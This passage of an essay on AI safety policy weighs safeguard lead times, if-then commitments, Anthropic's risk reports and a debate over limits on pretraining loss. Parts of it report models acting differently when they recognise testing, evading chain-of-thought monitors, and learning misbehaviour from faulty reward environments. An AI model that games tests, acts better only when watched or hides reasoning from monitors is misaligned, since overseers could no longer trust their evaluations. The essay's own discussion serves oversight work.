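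Being able to replace the model also helps whatever happens. The team can adopt a better model quickly, move to a cheaper one if progress stalls, or leave a supplier that raises its prices. Sengottuvelu doesn't want Ramp's features to depend too closely on one model's behaviour. But limiting that dependence keeps a team from taking full advantage of the model, and the team has to adjust its prompts and checks whenever it switches. Anthropic had to make several rounds of changes before its testing agent judged work sensibly.

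Switching models in the middle of a session costs more still. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for text that a model has recently processed and stored, but one model can't use another's stored text, so the new model has to process the whole session at full price. Switching between sessions is usually better.

Finally, a named person should be responsible for what the system does, particularly when an action is hard to undo. This matters if models stop improving, because they will keep making today's mistakes, and if they improve rapidly, because people will give them more important work. O'Reilly and Loukides advise keeping a person involved in high-stakes actions, giving agents only the access they need, and not letting an agent handle money unless someone can trace why it acted. Ramp's engineers also limit access, giving agents read-only keys to some systems.

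The time people spend on approvals depends on how many actions they have to approve. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes two minutes. Approving everything would take almost seven hours, and people would probably stop reading carefully long before they finished. If only five of the actions are hard to reverse, approving those takes ten minutes. Claude Code has an option where a second copy of Claude checks whether commands are safe, which further reduces the number of approvals. Anthropic recommends this only for tasks where users trust the general direction, and still sees a place for dedicated controls on some high-stakes actions. A team can relax its checks as models prove reliable on the team's own tests, as long as it is still clear who is responsible for the result.

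## Safety measures tied to capabilities that do not exist yet

A safeguard that arrives six months late can allow harm that nobody can undo. Thieves may already have copied a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which the developer can't recall, or people may have died in an attack. If the coding team finishes its memory system six months late, it loses some customers but can win others later.

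Safeguards take a long time to build. A company may need months to secure its model weights or to train a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and a legislature may need years to pass a law. The work therefore has to start before anyone has seen the capability it guards against. But starting too early has drawbacks. A filter for biological weapons also blocks legitimate requests from some vaccine researchers, and a law about a danger nobody has observed may require the wrong protection.

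Delays in safety measures matter more if AI improves quickly. In wave 9 of its expert panel (May and June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 was 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

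### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

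Someone who can put a rough price on both mistakes can work out how much risk of lateness to accept. If each month early and each month late has a fixed cost, the total expected cost is lowest when

chance of being late = cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the planner should accept a 10% chance of being late. That means planning for the date by which there is a 10% chance that models will have the capability, which can be years before the median date. For instance, the panel's experts estimated when an AI-driven event might kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Assuming that such an event happens by 2050, they gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031.

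The formula is less helpful for the worst outcomes, because a single month without protection might be long enough for a disaster, and people disagree enormously about how much preventing one is worth. But it does show why people who build safeguards need the early end of a forecast's range more than its middle.

### If-then commitments

Many developers have made commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky called these "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some companies name in advance the abilities that would create intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers could measure this by having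 novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

Such a commitment requires only a short forecast instead of a long one. The company needs to know that its next model won't reach the threshold before somebody tests it, but not whether models will get there in 2027 or 2035. If the company tests every two months and the measured ability doubles every four, the ability grows about 1.4-fold between tests. A company whose best model is at half the threshold can therefore expect to test again before a model reaches it.

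Progress isn't always that regular. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) analyses the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview. At the same doubling time, eight months of progress is a fourfold increase, which would take the company from half the threshold to twice the threshold between two tests. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but withheld the details from the public, so outsiders had little chance of predicting the gains.

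A company can reduce this risk by testing models during training and before its own staff rely on them. 机器之心 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a cooling-off period in which a company would wait some days before using a newly trained model for AI research. The wait would give testers time even when a model turns out much stronger than anyone forecast.

The tests also have to be informative, and the safeguard has to work. Anthropic fell short on both, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests of whether models could automate research had saturated, so it still rated that risk as low but with less confidence. It also disclosed a gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse that it had failed to notice for eleven months, while the "then" part of the commitment was nominally in place.

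When a test gives no clear answer, the developer has to decide what to do despite the uncertainty. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it hadn't established that the model did. Anthropic could take this precaution because the protections were ready.

### How early to start

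If the safeguard isn't ready when a model crosses the line, the company must hold the model back or break its commitment. So it still needs a forecast that covers the time the safeguard takes to build. If that takes L months and the measured ability doubles every d months, work must start when the ability reaches

starting level = threshold × 2^(−L/d)

If a safeguard takes nine months and the doubling time is four months, the starting level is 2^(−2.25), or about a fifth, of the threshold. For a threshold time horizon of 40 hours, that is about 8.4 hours. The last column of the table allows for one jump that puts models six months ahead of the trend, such as eight months of progress in two months.

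| Doubling time | Start at, if the trend holds | Start at, allowing for a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 9 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 3 hours |
| 3.6 months | 7 hours | 2 hours |

An official who assumes a doubling time of seven months would start work on the safeguard when models reach 16 hours. If the true doubling time is four months, models reach the threshold about five months later, and the safeguard is almost four months late. An official who assumes four months when the true figure is seven starts at 8 hours and finishes nearly seven months early. Old measurements make a late safeguard more likely. If the latest published figure is two months out of date, an official who assumes a four-month doubling time would have to start when that figure is at 15% of the threshold, instead of 21%.

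The calculation requires a measure that grows steadily, and many dangerous abilities have none. A trial with novices, for example, may produce only one success rate a year. Developers then have to substitute a general measure such as the time horizon, which may rise faster or slower than the ability that concerns them.

Holding a model back also sets its developer back against competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He calls this a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With horizons doubling every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Starting the security work six weeks earlier might have avoided much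 of the delay, but Anthropic would have had to expect the higher standard before adopting it.

### Forecasts in company policies and laws

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that a forecast alone can trigger. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

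On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before says that model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the assessment covers a single model, while the filing covers the direction of the research.

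When the threshold is a rate, it makes sense to let the condition apply once a company expects to cross it, because a change in rate takes months to confirm. A company that waited to observe a doubling would have worked at the new speed for much of a year before learning of it. The drawback is that the condition then depends on the company's own forecast, which outsiders can't easily check.

Anthropic's August risk report illustrates the drawback. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research a great deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. It suggested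 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The later estimate had an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3, which was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company with a yes-or-no threshold should publish its estimate and range as well as its verdict.

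Outside forecasts would not have settled the matter either. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. An official who relied on that forecast would have treated the doubling as a problem for a later year.

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must routinely divide serious risks into tiers and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for things like improvements in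 capability after the assessment.

This is close to what the lead-time calculation needs, since a developer can count back from an estimated date to the day work must start. A range without a stated probability is much less useful, because nobody can tell how likely the work is to be late. Scoring the estimates afterwards, as AI Digest did with its survey, would also help.

Other laws rely on a forecast that nobody is required to update. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that makes sense only if the models that need oversight will exceed it. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws rest largely on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

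Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 calculations. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company might in future stay at the frontier without a single run above that figure. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 since June. A lower threshold would cover more of today's models, but it too would go out of date if algorithms keep improving.

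### Pachocki's common limits

Companies could also try to slow the approach to dangerous capabilities to allow more time to develop safeguards. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits for this purpose, which would hold until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached a milestone. He hopes that a first limit will lead to a series of them, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

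Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects these monitors to work less well as loss falls, and models to recognise more often when they are being tested. He says he doesn't know what abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them today.

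That ignorance is a large part of the case for using loss. A test can only detect an ability that somebody thought to test for, but loss falls whenever a model gets better at predicting text, whatever the improvement later makes possible. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also claims that loss doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may bring risks of its own.

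Companies would first have to make their figures comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per piece. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company splits the passage into 250 pieces and the other into 400, their losses per piece are 0.80 and 0.50, and a minimum of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this difference, provided both companies use the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test text.

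### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December. He agreed that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but objected to basing a limit on loss.

Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's internal index.

Companies could also make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 reports several of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding a second training objective. The model could be just as strong after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, whereas a company that wanted a worse score on a general capability index would have to weaken its product or lie about it. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces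 the letter Z assigns zero probability to every word that contains one, so its loss is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective is cheating or ordinary research.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them rewards a model can teach the model to misbehave. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking faulty environments to some recent incidents.

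In support, Kaplan published misbehaviour scores for four models that went through later training together. The scores improved from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, which has the strongest. This is thin evidence, because there are only four models and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

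Some evidence also supports Pachocki. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, which leaves monitors less to read. He expects monitors to improve along with the models, but that is also a forecast, and an error in it would be hard to correct if people were relying on those monitors to reveal it.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements:

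- general capability after all training, for example with an index like the ECI
- how well models can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people

Independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would test the strongest unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and proposes that legislation require them. This would reduce the gaming, because the evaluators could examine how a company trained a model as well as the number it reported.

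### Whether a flawed limit is better than none

Any single number is prone to this kind of problem. Once a company's plans depend on a measure, its staff have a reason to change the number without changing what it is meant to measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Even if nobody manipulates the number, it misses kinds of progress that its designers didn't foresee, as the compute thresholds missed improvements in algorithms.

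Several measures together are harder to evade but raise more false alarms. Suppose each of four measures has a 70% chance of catching a dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. If any one measure is enough to stop a model and their errors are independent, together they catch 99% of dangerous models but also stop 19% of safe ones. They would catch fewer dangerous models if they shared a blind spot.

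Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. Progress could surge if the limit ended, but they argue that a delay does net harm only if the surge outweighs the time gained, and the companies might lift the limit gradually. They expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and improve the standard over time. Their larger concern is that today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, companies could comply fully with the limit and still produce the outcome it was meant to prevent.

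The consequences of waiting for proof before building a safeguard are more predictable. If the safeguard takes nine months to build, work starts the day a test confirms that a model has passed the capability threshold, and ability doubles every four months, models will be at almost five times the threshold when the safeguard is ready. A government that waits may also have only blunt measures left. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released.

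Acting on forecasts alone would also be wasteful, because many of them will be wrong. An official can limit the waste by splitting the work into two stages. Suppose designing and testing a safeguard, which costs little and restricts nobody, takes the first six of the nine months, and putting it into force takes the last three. The design work should start when models reach about a fifth of the threshold. The official can wait until they reach about three-fifths before imposing anything on developers or users, and can drop the plan if progress stalls before that.
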